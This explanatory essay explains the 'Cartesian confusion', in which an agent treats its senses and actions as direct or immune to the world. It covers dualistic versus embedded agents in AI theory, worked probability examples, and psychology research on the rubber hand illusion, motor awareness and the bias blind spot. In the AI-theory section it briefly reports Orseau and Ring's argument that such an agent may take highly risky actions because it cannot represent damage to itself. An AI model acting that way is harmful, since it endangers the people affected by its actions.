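# Cartesian confusion: why agents take themselves to observe and act on reality directly

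## What the Cartesian confusion is

The Cartesian confusion is an agent's mistake about its own place in the world. The agent reasons as if it observed and acted on the world directly, or as if its senses and thinking were outside the world and nothing in it could alter them. An agent here, as is usual in artificial intelligence and decision theory, is anything that takes in information and uses it to choose actions, such as a person, a robot or a chess program. An agent can draw flawless inferences from its evidence and still make the mistake, because the mistake is in what it considered possible before it saw the evidence.

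### The loop between agent and world

Formal work on agents usually starts from a loop in which the agent acts, the world changes, some trace of the change comes back to the agent, and the agent acts again. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes an agent that chooses an action at each time step and receives a percept, which is one unit of input. The actions and percepts so far make up the history, and a policy is a rule that gives the next action for every possible history. In AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learning agent, a percept consists of an observation and a reward.

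An agent's percepts and actions pass through an interface made up of its sensors and effectors, or input and output channels. A person has eyes and hands, while a program may have only text input and output. *Optimal Control of Sensor-Induced Illusions on Robotic Agents* (2025) formalizes this interface using a set of all possible states of the universe, agents included, and a sensor mapping that assigns an observation to each state. The robot receives only the observation. If two states produce the same observation, the robot cannot tell them apart by looking, and its internal model may be wrong about what lies beyond the sensor.

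What an agent can learn from its percepts also depends on its hypothesis class, the set of possible worlds to which it can assign probability. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how well that hypothesis predicted the latest percept, then rescales the results to sum to one. This can raise a hypothesis from one in a thousand to near certainty, but it can't raise one that starts at zero or is missing from the class. *Embedded World-Models* (2018), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group working on the theory of AI, describes a basic difficulty for agents that are smaller than the world they model, which is that the real world is not among their hypotheses.

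A Cartesian agent, often called "dualistic", is one that a model treats as separate from its environment and connected to it only by fixed input and output channels. *Cartesian agent-environment boundary*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, explains that nothing in such a universe can kill the agent or change how it processes information. The universe can only send the agent sensory data in a format it reads.

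An embedded agent is part of the world it models and acts on, and can be changed by it. People are embedded agents, and so is every computer that runs a program. Arbital's *Cartesian agent* gives the example of eating a mushroom that makes a person think differently. The person can see and taste the mushroom, but its effect on their thinking does not come through the senses. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, list four features of such agents: they lack well-defined input and output channels, they are smaller than their environment, they can reason about and improve themselves, and they are made of parts like those of everything else.

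Everitt and colleagues state the difference as a difference between probability models. In the dualistic model, each action *a* comes with a probability distribution over percepts, and that is all the agent needs in order to plan. In the model that they call physicalistic, the world also has a hidden state *s*, which contains information about the agent that the agent itself lacks. For a single action *a* followed by a single percept *e*, the probabilities factor as

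P(s, a, e) = P(s) × P(a | s) × P(e | s, a).

The dualistic model leaves out the middle factor, through which the state of the world affects what the agent does. When that factor is included, an action is evidence about the world as well as a means to an end. For example, looking at cat pictures online may be a way to procrastinate and also a sign that the air in the room is bad.

Everitt and colleagues call the dualistic model accurate for programs that play chess, go or video games, and say this explains its popularity in AI research. A chess program runs on a chip that can overheat, but no move on the board heats the chip. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* deliberately assumes a Cartesian boundary to analyse how different agents work. The confusion arises when an agent or its designer mistakes the model's boundary for a fact about the machine.

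### Two assumptions

The Cartesian confusion combines two distinct assumptions. In the immediacy assumption, the agent ignores the interface between itself and the world, treating its observations as the state of the world and its decisions as the effects those decisions have. In the exemption assumption, the agent treats its own interface and reasoning as fixed and unaffected by the world.

An agent can make either assumption without the other. A driver who takes a mirage for a pool of water makes the immediacy assumption, but by wearing a seat belt she accepts that a crash could stop her from seeing and deciding. AIXI makes only the other assumption. It infers worlds from its percepts without confusing the two, but none of its hypotheses is about damage to itself.

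*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) illustrates the second assumption with a wall between agent and environment. Sensory information comes in through a small slit. Hutter's framework adds another slit for outgoing motor signals, and the wall is otherwise solid. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, made the point more bluntly on the podcast AXRP (2021). She said that the classical approach to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, treats the agent as two channels and includes no physical world.

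Soares uses a small game, "Heating Up", to show what is missed when an agent is modeled as separate from its environment. An agent faces a box of ten prizes, each worth 1, that will release one prize to anyone who asks. The agent can also crack the box open and take all ten, but to do so it must reverse a hash, which takes an enormous amount of computation. The box contains a thermometer and destroys its prizes if it detects too much heat coming from the agent, so an agent that runs too hot gets nothing whatever it does. A sensible agent would consider how hot its own thinking will make it. Hutter's framework can't represent this heat, because the environment receives only the agent's actions, and heat is not an action. The agent can therefore lose the game even if its input and output channels work perfectly, because the framework ignores the physical effects of its reasoning.

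Orseau and Ring (2012) argue in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* that an agent may tend toward highly risky behaviour if it does not recognise that something outside it could alter its memory or computing hardware. This is an argument from the structure of the model, not a finding about any machine, but the inference is simple, because a planner gives no weight to a loss it cannot represent.

### Why "Cartesian"?

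The name seems a poor fit at first, because René Descartes did not believe that the mind has direct access to the world. In the *Meditations* (1641), the mind is immediately aware only of its own ideas and has to reason from these to the existence of anything else. Descartes also knew that the body's signals can mislead. In the Sixth Meditation, he compares the nerve from the foot to a cord. A pull anywhere along it, even far from the foot, makes the mind feel a pain in the foot.

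Descartes argued that he was a thinking thing that takes up no space, distinct from his body and able to exist without it. Writers on AI borrowed this separation when they called an agent Cartesian. Such an agent may know that it sits behind a channel and has to infer what lies on the other side. Its error is to assume that the channel cannot be altered and that nothing can affect the agent except through it. The comparison with Descartes is imperfect, because he recognised that nerves could be damaged or pulled in the wrong place, whereas the channels of a formal Cartesian agent stay as the model defines them.

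Naive realism is the opposing view, that people perceive things themselves directly and not ideas of them. Philosophers who defend this claim about what people perceive still accept that eyes have to work and that illusions happen. The everyday habit of the same name is cruder, because people go from "it looks wet" to "it is wet" without considering the eye's role. This is the immediacy assumption applied to perception. The habit mistakenly ignores the channel, whereas the Cartesian agent includes the channel but mistakenly assumes that nothing can harm it. People fall into the habit easily because they mostly don't recognise their mental models as models, a property of the models that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger calls transparency.

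### A thermometer and a switch

Suppose a room is hot with probability 0.2 and otherwise cold. A thermometer shows either "hot" or "cold". It is stuck on "hot" with probability 0.1, regardless of the temperature, and is otherwise accurate. The agent reads "hot".

An agent that ignores the sensor takes the reading for the temperature and is certain that the room is hot. An agent that models the sensor considers both ways in which the reading could have come about. The room may be hot, in which case the thermometer shows "hot" whether or not it is stuck; this has probability 0.2. Or the room is cold and the thermometer is stuck, which has probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. So

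P(hot | reading "hot") = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.08) = 0.2 / 0.28 ≈ 0.71.

The gap between 1 and 0.71 can lead the first agent to a worse decision. Suppose opening the windows gains 1 if the room is hot and loses 4 if it is cold. The first agent expects to gain 1, so it opens them. The second agent, at 0.71, expects to lose about 0.43 by opening them, so it leaves them shut. The first agent would also pay nothing for a second thermometer, because it thinks there is nothing left to find out.

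Looking at the same thermometer again does not help, because a stuck thermometer stays stuck. Ten more readings of "hot" leave the probability at 0.71. An agent whose model of the sensor wrongly assumed that each reading fails independently would move to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01), or about 0.96, after the second reading.

The exemption assumption is an error of this kind, but harder to correct. Suppose that a splash of water raises the chance that the thermometer sticks from 0.1 to 0.5, and that the agent splashed it a moment ago while watering the plants. The correct probability after a reading of "hot" is now 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), about 0.33. An agent that assumes nothing in the room can change the error rate still arrives at 0.71. It distinguishes the reading from the temperature and calculates correctly, but ignores the effect of the splash on the thermometer. If its hypothesis class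 contains no world in which the error rate can change, further readings will not correct this mistake.

An agent can make the same two errors about its actions. A heater has a switch that works with probability 0.9. An agent that confuses its decision with the effect presses the switch and is certain that the heater is on. Suppose a running heater warms the room within an hour 95% of the time, and the room stays cold without it. If the room is still cold after an hour, an agent that models the switch considers two explanations: the switch failed, with probability 0.1, or the switch worked but the heater is slow, with probability 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. It concludes that the switch failed with probability 0.1 / 0.145, about 0.69, and goes to check it. The first agent can only conclude that the heater is slow, so it waits.

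For actions, the exemption assumption is that the agent will at least try to do whatever it plans to do. Everitt and colleagues note that an environment containing the agent might modify the agent's algorithm, so that it takes actions it didn't plan. A broken switch can stop a press from turning on the heater, but something can also fail earlier, between the agent's plan and the press.

### The terms and their history

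"Cartesian confusion" is not an established term. The usual terms in the literature are Cartesianism, dualistic agents and the Cartesian boundary. *Beyond the Cartesian Illusion* (2026) has the closest recent wording, and uses "illusion" for the assumption that agents have perfect access, in all directions, to one shared coordinate system. That is a special case of the immediacy assumption, and it matters most when one agent has to work out what another can see.

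Other uses of "Cartesian" have less to do with the confusion. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) uses "Cartesian agency" for a language model joined to engineered software that runs its tools, stores its memory and enforces its permissions. The paper explicitly makes no metaphysical claim, and it treats the cut between model and software as a design decision with benefits and drawbacks. An agent built this way doesn't have to hold any false beliefs about itself. In physics, *Quantum interfaces* uses "cartesian cut" for the division that makes one of two interacting systems the observer and the other the object.

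The idea of the embedded agent has a fairly short history. Orseau and Ring wrote in 2012 that the usual framework, with agent and environment as separate entities, was "reminiscent of dualism", and they proposed a formal measure of intelligence for agents that their environment computes and can modify. Bensinger's *The Problem with AIXI* (2014) closed a series of LessWrong posts about what he called naturalized induction. His *Naturalized Induction* defines this as the problem of building a reasoner that treats itself, its data and its hypotheses as part of the physical world it describes. Such a reasoner needs bridge hypotheses about which physical states correspond to its own percepts, thoughts and decisions. Soares's report, which MIRI announced in *New report* on 22 January 2015, took up the same problem. By November 2018 MIRI listed naturalized induction as one of several problems under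 "embedded world-models", which was one part of embedded agency. MIRI had earlier called the larger subject "naturalized agency", but changed the name because computer scientists kept asking what "naturalized" meant. Pace and Noosphere89's *Embedded Agency*, a reference entry that shares its title with Demski and Garrabrant's survey, still describes the subject as "not a fully formalized research agenda".

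## The rubber hand and the misdirected line: why contact seems direct to people

The agent with the thermometer can see that it has one, but people mostly use their senses without noticing them. They have little reason to notice, because what they see, feel and intend usually agrees. Psychologists have used screens, mirrors and paintbrushes to disrupt this agreement and find out what people take for granted about it.

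### A touch felt in the wrong hand

In 1998 Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen described a way to make people feel a touch in a rubber hand. Each of their ten subjects sat with the left arm on a small table, hidden behind a screen, and kept looking at a life-sized rubber left hand and arm placed in front of them. The experimenters stroked the rubber hand and the hidden hand with two small paintbrushes, matching the timing of the strokes as closely as they could. After ten minutes the subjects described the experience in their own words, then said on a questionnaire whether they had experienced each of nine effects. They seemed to feel the brush they could see, as if the rubber hand had sensed it. Without being prompted, eight of the ten wrote of the rubber hand as their own.

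A second experiment tested whether the illusion also disturbs proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are. Subjects closed their eyes and drew the right index finger along a straight edge under the table until it seemed level with the left one. They did this three times before and three times after a long period of stroking. Their later reaches landed on average 23 mm nearer to the rubber hand, and the shift was larger in people who reported a longer-lasting illusion. The experimenters put a small delay between the two brushes for a control group. That group reported the illusion for 7% of the period, compared with 42% in the group with matched strokes, and its reaches shifted 13 mm away from the rubber hand.

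*Multisensory Integration Dominates Hypnotisability and Expectations in the Rubber Hand Illusion* (Slater and Ehrsson, 2022) sets out the usual explanation. Sight, touch and proprioception reach the brain as separate signals, and the brain combines them when they probably have a common cause. If someone sees a brush touch a hand and feels a touch at the same moment, the hand is almost always her own. The brain combines the signals automatically, even when she knows that the hand she sees isn't hers.

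A calculation with invented figures shows how people can feel that a rubber hand is their own while knowing that it isn't. Suppose the perceptual process starts with a probability of only 0.01 that the hand in view is one's own. If it is, 95% of the strokes one sees coincide with strokes one feels. If it isn't, 20% coincide by chance. Each coincidence multiplies the odds by 0.95 / 0.2 = 4.75, so the probability reaches about 0.52 after three strokes and 0.96 after five. The subject, however, knows that an experimenter is timing both brushes. Anyone who takes this into account expects the strokes to coincide whoever owns the hand, so the probability stays at 0.01. On this reading, the experimenter is in the person's hypothesis class but missing from that of the perceptual process.

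### How much of the illusion is suggestion?

Botvinick and Cohen's subjects may have guessed what the experimenters hoped to hear. Psychologists call the cues that give participants beliefs about an experiment's aim "demand characteristics". Lush, Seth and Dienes (2021) note in *Hypothesis awareness confounds asynchronous control conditions in indirect measures* that these cues can come from any part of the situation, and that participants who pick them up may fake or imagine an effect.

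Lush, Botan and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Trait phenomenological control predicts experience of mirror synaesthesia* that some participants produce the experience itself. People differ in how well they can change their experience to fit an expectation, while the change feels involuntary. Lush and colleagues call this ability phenomenological control, and hypnosis scales measure it. If the rubber hand illusion draws on this ability, more hypnotisable people should report a stronger illusion.

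They tested 353 people. They told 114 to expect the illusion when the brushes moved together, told 115 to expect it when the brushes moved out of step, and told 124 nothing. The instructions failed to change what people expected, so this part of the study could not establish whether expectations cause the illusion. In the group without instructions, the illusion appeared as usual. After synchronous stroking, agreement with the illusion statements averaged 0.9 on a scale from −3 to +3, and the felt position of the hand moved by 0.93 cm. After asynchronous stroking, the figures were −0.7 and 0.38 cm.

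When Lush and colleagues then pooled the three groups, hypnotisability accounted for about 9% of the variation in illusion ratings after synchronous stroking and about 2% of the variation in felt position. They had not preregistered these analyses. Their preregistered tests used the difference between the two kinds of stroking, and neither gave clear evidence of a link.

The dispute came to centre on that difference. In *No specific relationship between hypnotic suggestibility and the rubber hand illusion*, Ehrsson, Fotopoulou and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data and argued that the difference is the proper measure because it removes whatever affects both conditions alike. Across all 353 people, the ratings were 5.7 times more likely if hypnotisability had no link to this difference than if it had one. Hypnotisability also predicted ratings after asynchronous stroking and agreement with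 a statement about a visual hallucination, so it seems to raise agreement generally. The least hypnotisable quarter of the participants still reported the illusion.

Lush and Seth (2022) replied to this criticism that asynchronous stroking is not a neutral control, because participants expect less from it. Someone with little phenomenological control can meet that expectation just by ticking a lower number. They also looked at the questionnaire statements separately. Agreement that the touch seemed to come from the rubber hand was high, at 1.9 and 1.2 for the two touch statements, but agreement that the hand felt like one's own averaged only 0.7. Their model predicted clear agreement with the ownership statement only among roughly the most hypnotisable third.

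Slater and Ehrsson reanalysed the data from the same 353 people, adding participants' expectations to the model. Synchronous stroking produced higher ratings at every level of hypnotisability. The timing of the strokes mattered two to three times as much as the other factors, and expectations hardly mattered. This partly answers Lush and Seth's objection, though a rating given beforehand may miss expectations that form during the stroking. Results from an independent sample were consistent with these findings. Fiorio, Modenese and Cesari (2020), in *The rubber hand illusion in hypnosis provides new insights*, compared 21 highly hypnotisable people with 19 who were hard to hypnotise. The highly hypnotisable group reported more ownership overall, but the timing of the strokes made a similar difference in both groups.

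In *Conscious awareness, sensory integration, and evidence accumulation in bodily self-perception* (2025), Lanfranco, Katyal and colleagues used a method that relies less on ratings. Robot arms tapped the participant's hidden hand and two visible rubber hands six times in 12 seconds. The taps on one rubber hand were always in time with those on the real hand, while the taps on the other were between 18 and 150 milliseconds out of step. Participants then chose the rubber hand that felt more like their own. They picked the synchronous hand more often than chance when the delay was 31 milliseconds or longer, but not when it was 18.

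Participants could have noticed the delay and picked the better-timed hand, whatever they felt. Lanfranco and colleagues therefore kept the timing the same but turned the rubber hands by 90 degrees, an impossible position for one's own hand. Choices fell to chance at every delay. If participants had been judging timing alone, they should have done as well as before. This result is hard to explain by suggestion alone, although Lush and Seth had already warned that forced choices may be no safer from demand characteristics than questionnaires.

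Suggestion probably explains part of what people report, and ownership ratings are the most susceptible to it. But even if suggestion explained everything, contact with the hand would be no more direct. In Lush and colleagues' account, people produce the feeling themselves but experience it as something that happens to them. The feeling would then depend more on expectation and less on touch and sight, but people would be just as unaware of where it came from.

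### The line that looked straight

People can be equally unaware of what their own hands are doing. Fourneret and Jeannerod (1998), in *Limited Conscious Monitoring of Motor Performance in Normal Subjects*, had people draw lines straight ahead on a graphic tablet. A mirror hid the drawing hand and showed a line from a computer screen in its place. This line followed the hand exactly on some trials, and on others the computer turned it left or right by 2, 5, 7 or 10 degrees. The subjects compensated by steering the hand the opposite way, so that the line in the mirror ran straight.

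Let *h* be the angle of the hand's path, counted to the right of straight ahead, and *b* the bias that the computer adds. The subject sees a line at the angle

*h* + *b*.

To make the line look straight, the subject has to make this sum zero. If the bias is 10 degrees to the right, the subject has to move the hand 10 degrees to the left. The subject sees only the sum, so anyone who concludes from a straight-looking line that the hand went straight has assumed that *b* is zero, which is a simple case of the immediacy assumption.

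After each trial, Fourneret and Jeannerod asked the subjects which way their hand had gone. On the biased trials, the subjects grossly underestimated how far it had strayed. Nine of them got the direction wrong, and four got it right. Putting a movement into words may be hard, so in a second session the subjects drew the direction with their eyes closed, but they still did poorly.

The subjects' joints and muscles signaled the hand's real path throughout, but when vision and the felt position of the hand disagreed by a few degrees, most subjects' reports followed vision. Fourneret and Jeannerod concluded that normal subjects are not aware of the signals their own movements generate. That is a strong conclusion to draw from thirteen people, four of whom knew at least which way they had veered.

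People do notice when visual feedback is distorted enough. In *Motor awareness and dissociable levels of action representation*, subjects performed a tracking task while the experimenters rotated the visual feedback. Subjects could not tell a 20-degree rotation from none, although they made larger errors and changed the direction of their movements. They did notice a 60-degree rotation.

People can also correct a movement before they become aware of the error, or without ever becoming aware of it. Melvyn Goodale and colleagues had people point at a target and moved it by several degrees while their eyes were jumping towards it. The subjects did not see the target move, yet their hands changed course and went to its new position. In an experiment by Umberto Castiello and colleagues, people began correcting their movements more than 200 milliseconds before they became aware that a target had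 jumped. So the nervous system uses the error, even though people leave it out when they describe the action.

### From a motor command to a feeling of control

It is odd that people feel in control of their movements when they are so poorly informed about them. Haggard (2026), in *Sense of Agency*, defines the sense of agency as the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world. He distinguishes this experience from who actually did what. A person can feel that she did something she didn't do, or do something and feel no responsibility for the outcome.

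The best-known explanation is the comparator account, which grew out of a puzzle that Hermann von Helmholtz studied in the nineteenth century. Whenever the eyes move, the image shifts across the retina, but the room seems to stand still. Helmholtz proposed that the brain uses the command to move the eyes to predict this shift, then subtracts the prediction from the signal it receives from the retina.

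The same scheme applies to a person who reaches for a cup. Her brain sends a motor command to the muscles and a copy of the command, called the efference copy, to an internal model of the arm. The internal model uses the copy to predict where the arm should go and what the movement should look and feel like. As the arm moves, the eyes, skin and joints send back signals about what it did. The comparator subtracts these signals from the prediction. If the difference is zero, she feels that she moved her arm, but if it is large, the movement feels as if something else caused it.

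The account explains why people find it hard to tickle themselves. In one experiment, participants rated a touch on the palm as less tickly when they moved the foam-tipped rod themselves than when an experimenter did, because they could predict the touch from their own command. The account also explains what patients told the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield in the 1950s. When he stimulated their motor cortex during surgery, they moved in a smooth, coordinated way that looked voluntary, but they said that he had caused the movements. They had issued no command of their own, so they had no prediction for the movements to match.

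On one version of the account, when a movement goes as predicted, the person is aware of the prediction and hardly aware of the movement. This fits the misdirected line, because the subjects planned a straight line and saw one. It also fits anosognosia, in which some people with a paralysed arm insist that they have just raised it. The intention still produces a prediction, but the patient doesn't notice that no movement followed. The patient is like the agent that pressed the heater's switch and was certain that the heater was on.

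Haggard describes two difficulties for the comparator account. First, when an action goes exactly to plan, the comparator's output is zero, and it is unclear how the absence of a signal could produce a positive experience of control. A cook, for example, may celebrate a soufflé that tastes just as she predicted. Second, people also seem to work out afterwards that they did something, as they might work out who left a window open.

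Haggard's own experiments bear on this second point. When people press a key that sounds a tone 250 milliseconds later, they judge the press to be slightly later than it was and the tone slightly earlier. The effect vanishes if something else moves their finger, so psychologists use it as an indirect measure of agency. Moore and Haggard varied how often the tone followed the press. When it usually did, the press seemed late even on trials without a tone, so predicting the tone must have been enough to cause the shift. When the tone was less likely, the press seemed late only on trials where the tone sounded, so the tone itself had changed when the earlier press seemed to happen.

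Mylopoulos (2014), in *Agentive awareness is not sensory awareness*, doubts that there is any special sensation of acting for a comparator to produce. The tickling experiments show at most that people feel the effects of their actions less strongly, and don't show how the movement itself feels. She also cites an experiment by Desantis and colleagues in which participants' key presses caused every tone, but the participants believed some tones had another cause. They judged the tones quieter when they believed they had caused them. The belief about agency altered the sensation, whereas on the comparator account the sensation should support the belief.

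### Taking credit for someone else's stop

In 1999, the psychologists Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley argued that the feeling of having willed an action is an inference from circumstances. They proposed that people make this inference when a thought about the action comes just before it, matches it, and no other cause is obvious. They tested the idea in an experiment named after the "I Spy" picture books.

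A participant and a second person, who secretly worked for the experimenters, rested their hands on a board mounted on a computer mouse. Together they moved a cursor over a screen of small objects and stopped it about every 30 seconds. Both wore headphones, and the participant heard words that sometimes named objects on the screen. On some trials, the second person had instructions to stop the cursor on a particular object, and the participant heard that object's name 30 seconds before the stop, 5 seconds before, 1 second before, or 1 second after. She then marked on a line how much she had intended the stop, as opposed to letting it happen. Participants claimed more intention when they heard the word 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop than when they heard it 30 seconds before or 1 second after.

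The common summary, that people claimed actions that weren't theirs, overstates what was measured. The participant's hand was on the board, so she was more than a bystander, and neither end of the rating line let her say that she had no part in the stop. The timing of the word raised her rating but did not make her certain. She also had good reason to be unsure, because two people were moving one mouse, whereas someone who lifts a cup alone can rely on the motor command and the signals from her arm.

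Critics have objected most to Wegner's conclusion that the experience of conscious will is an illusion. The philosopher Alfred Mele has rightly argued that experiments of this kind do not show that intentions never cause actions. If people sometimes misjudge their part in a stop, the feeling of conscious will can be wrong, but it may still be right nearly all the time.

A person's feeling of having done something depends on predictions, feedback and sometimes what happened around the action, any of which can mislead her. Yet to her, the feeling seems like plain knowledge of what she did.

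### Models that do not look like models

Metzinger's notion of transparency offers one explanation of why perception and action seem immediate. In *Being No One* (2003), he argues that the brain builds models of the world and of the person in it. The less people can attend to the earlier stages of processing that produce a model, the more transparent it is. When a model is fully transparent, people have no sign that it is a model, so they experience its content as the world. The term suggests a clean window, which people look through without noticing the glass.

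Transparency comes in degrees. Someone who takes off her glasses sees a blurred street and knows at once that the blur comes from her eyes. A person who realises that she is dreaming still sees the dream but no longer takes it for reality. Metzinger calls such experiences opaque, because the person is aware of them as representations. Ordinary thoughts are opaque too, because people usually recognise a thought about a tiger as a thought.

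He extends this to the self. People have a model of their own body and mind, and because the model is transparent, they take themselves to be in direct touch with both. In the rubber hand experiment, the subject feels the touch in the wrong place but has no access to the comparison of strokes that led to the feeling, so it seems direct to her. In the mirror experiment, the subject is aware of drawing a straight line but not of the corrections that kept it straight.

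Metzinger also gives an evolutionary reason. An animal needs to know that a wolf is nearby, but would gain little from knowing that its brain is representing a wolf. This argument is plausible, but it only concerns what would have been useful and isn't evidence of what happened.

In Lanfranco and colleagues' experiment, participants also rated how clear the feeling of ownership was after each choice between the rubber hands. These ratings began to track correct choices at a delay of 31 milliseconds, the same delay at which participants began to choose correctly. The researchers had expected correct choices at delays too short to affect the ratings. People therefore seem well aware of which hand feels like theirs. This is compatible with transparency, which concerns the steps before the feeling, but it counts against the idea that most of the processing behind body ownership is completely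 hidden.

Transparency explains why an experience seems direct, but not why people believe it. They believe it unless they know about the channel from another source. Botvinick and Cohen's subjects felt the brush on the rubber hand, but they had seen the hand, knew that a screen hid their own, and knew that rubber feels nothing. Fourneret and Jeannerod's subjects had no such hint that a computer had turned their line by a few degrees, and most of them reported the movement they seemed to have made.

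### Is the ordinary view a mistake?

Many philosophers and some psychologists would reject the claim that people experience a model and take it for the world. It would mean that everyone who has ever said "I see a cup" was confused, and the rubber hand illusion seems to be too little evidence for such a broad conclusion.

Direct realists hold that a person looking at a cup sees the cup itself. They accept that this takes light, eyes and nerves, but they say these only enable her to see the cup and aren't things she sees. Similarly, a person on the telephone hears her friend, even though a line carries the friend's voice. On this view, perception is "direct" when a person perceives the object and not something else in its place, however long the causal chain.

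James Gibson, the founder of ecological psychology, gave this position a scientific form. He argued that surfaces structure the light reaching a moving observer richly enough for her to pick up what is around her without inferring it. In *Concept Pluralism, Direct Perception, and the Fragility of Presence*, Noë (2015) recounts Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's 1981 objection that this cannot explain how someone sees the Pole Star. They argued that nothing in the pattern of light reaching her retina marks it as the Pole Star, so she has to use what she knows to represent it as that star.

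Noë rejects the idea that perception needs a judgement of this kind, though he agrees that it needs understanding. A fluent reader doesn't see squiggles and then decide that they are words. In his earlier *Précis of Action in Perception* (2006), he attacks what Susan Hurley called the input-output picture, in which perception carries the world into the mind, thought happens in the middle, and action carries the result out again. Formal models of agents start from the same loop. For Noë, it is the whole animal that perceives, and his model is a blind person tapping her way through a cluttered room. A perceiver grasps in practice how sensations change as she moves, for instance that things loom larger as she walks towards them. He holds that perception consists in using this skill to explore, not in building an inner representation.

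Noë's best evidence comes from goggles that swap left and right. If perception were just input, people wearing them should see a normal scene reversed. Ivo Kohler's subjects instead reported that their seeing partly broke down. Walls slanted, roads arched like waves and houses seemed to topple whenever the head moved. The light reaching their eyes was sharp and carried as much information as before, but it varied differently with movement. Noë infers that seeing depends on knowing how the light varies as we move.

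After a while the wearers did see things reversed. A left hand looked as if it were on the right but still felt as if it were on the left. Later it felt and sounded as if it were on the right too. Only those who moved about and handled things reached the last stage, in which objects on the left looked as if they were on the left again. When they took the goggles off, the confusion came back.

These findings count against a camera-like view of perception, but they do not rule out internal models. The comparator account includes a model that predicts how sensations will change with movement. Its defenders can say that the goggles made those predictions wrong and that weeks of activity retrained the model. Noë is more persuasive on the narrower point that a causal process can be part of perceiving without standing between the perceiver and the thing perceived.

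If that is correct, people are not wrong to say they see the cup, or to feel in touch with it. The immediacy assumption must then be a mistake in reasoning, which people make when they draw conclusions and plan as though the channel could not fail.

In that form it is a mistake on Noë's theory too. He says that in the second stage with the goggles, visual experience has acquired false content. A wearer who reaches for a cup where it appears to be will miss it, whether her brain has a faulty model or she has yet to master a new skill. To correct herself she must allow for the goggles. If anything, she has more to allow for on Noë's view, since he thinks perception depends on her movements as well as her eyes. The equation for the mirror experiment also holds whichever theory of perception is right. A direct realist and a follower of Metzinger both see a line at *h* + *b*, and neither can work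 out *h* without some view about *b*.

Allowing for the channel doesn't mean doubting it all day long. If it fails with probability *p*, a failure would cost *L*, and a reliable check costs *c*, then checking pays only when

*p* × *L* > *c*.

Eyes in daylight fail so rarely that the expected loss from trusting them is tiny for most purposes, and a person who touched every cup before believing in it would get little done. The subjects at the mirror came to no harm by misjudging their hands. If one of them had drawn a 20 cm line under a 10-degree bias, her hand would have ended about 3.5 cm to the side of where she thought it was, which could matter if there were a hot drink beside the tablet. Someone who weighs this risk and decides not to check has still considered that the channel might be wrong. Under the immediacy assumption, *p* is zero, so no possible loss, however large, seems to justify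 a check.

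## People who exempt themselves

Unlike the subjects at the mirror, people who disagree about a fact have a hint that something is wrong, since at least one of them must be mistaken. But each usually suspects the other. Most people accept that upbringing, self-interest and party loyalty distort what others believe, but find it much harder to accept that these distort their own beliefs too.

### Three tenets of naive realism

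In psychology, "naive realism" describes how people treat their opinions as well as their perceptions. Lee Ross and Andrew Ward set it out in 1996 as three tenets, listed in an encyclopedia entry on doc.surf. People believe they see the world objectively. They expect others who have the same information and interpret it rationally to agree with them. They assume that those who disagree are ignorant, irrational or biased.

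A small example shows where this reasoning goes wrong. Anna and Ben interview the same applicant and score him out of ten. Each score is the applicant's merit *m* plus the interviewer's own bias, *a* for Anna and *b* for Ben. Anna gives him 8 and Ben gives him 4, so

(*m* + *a*) − (*m* + *b*) = *a* − *b* = 4.

The applicant's merit cancels out, so the 4-point gap between the scores is only the difference between Anna's bias and Ben's. Like the subjects at the mirror, Anna leaves out her own bias and concludes that Ben scored the applicant 4 points too low. But if she has no reason to think that either of them is more biased than the other, or biased in a particular direction, her best guess is that she scored 2 points too high and Ben 2 points too low.

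In the Association for Psychological Science's *Peace in the Middle East May Be Impossible*, Ross describes how this leads each side in a conflict to expect its opponents to agree once they have listened. When the opponents listen and still disagree, that side decides they are biased.

### The bias blind spot

In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) compared how biased people think they are with how biased they think others are. They gave 24 Stanford students descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for success but blaming failure on circumstances. The descriptions used the words "effect" or "tendency" instead of "bias". On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated how strongly they showed each bias and how strongly the average American did. They rated themselves lower on all eight, with an average of 5.31 for themselves and 6.75 for the average American.

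Stanford students might well reason better than the average American, so the next year 30 students compared themselves with their classmates instead. The gap shrank but remained, at 5.05 against 5.85, though it was statistically reliable for only four of the eight biases taken individually. The students also rated three failings that people tend to notice in themselves: procrastination, fear of public speaking, and the planning fallacy (underestimating how long a job will take). On these they rated themselves slightly worse than their classmates, but the difference could have been due to chance.

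Pronin and colleagues then asked 76 travellers at San Francisco's airport to compare their own susceptibility to 16 biases with that of the other travellers there that day. Six raters had sorted the biases by how aware people are of showing them. The travellers rated themselves about half a point less susceptible than others to the biases that people rarely notice in themselves, and no less susceptible to the rest.

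Vanity could also explain this result, because the biases that people rarely notice were mostly the ones the raters thought reflected worst on a person. How bad a bias looked predicted the travellers' claims better (a correlation of 0.70) than how hard it was to notice (0.42). Pronin and colleagues suggest that the two go together because people try to get rid of the ugly failings they notice in themselves, which leaves mostly the ones they don't notice.

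People deny a bias even when they have just shown it. In another study, 91 students compared themselves with the average Stanford student on six traits, including dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average. They then read that 70 to 80% of people do this, and predicted how they would score on objective measures. Only 24% of the 79 expected a less flattering result, while 63% stood by their ratings and 13% thought they had been too modest. If about half of the 91, or 46 students, really were better than average, then at least 14 of the 60 who stood by their ratings or thought them too modest were wrong.

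In the last study, 20 pairs of students took a fake test of "social intelligence". The experimenter told one student in each pair that she had scored in the 80th percentile and the other that she had scored in the 30th. In 15 pairs, the student with the high score thought the test was more valid than her partner did. The students in these pairs then read about people's tendency to think well of tests they do well on. On a scale from 1 to 7, they said that the score had influenced their partner's opinion (4.30) more than their own (3.57).

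Nearly all of this difference came from the winners, who rated their own bias at 3.67 and their partner's at 5.00. The losers gave ratings of 3.40 and 3.60. The winners may have been partly right, because they had rated the test only about half a point above the middle of the scale, while the losers had rated it nearly two points below. But every score was made up, so no one's result was a reason to think the test good or bad.

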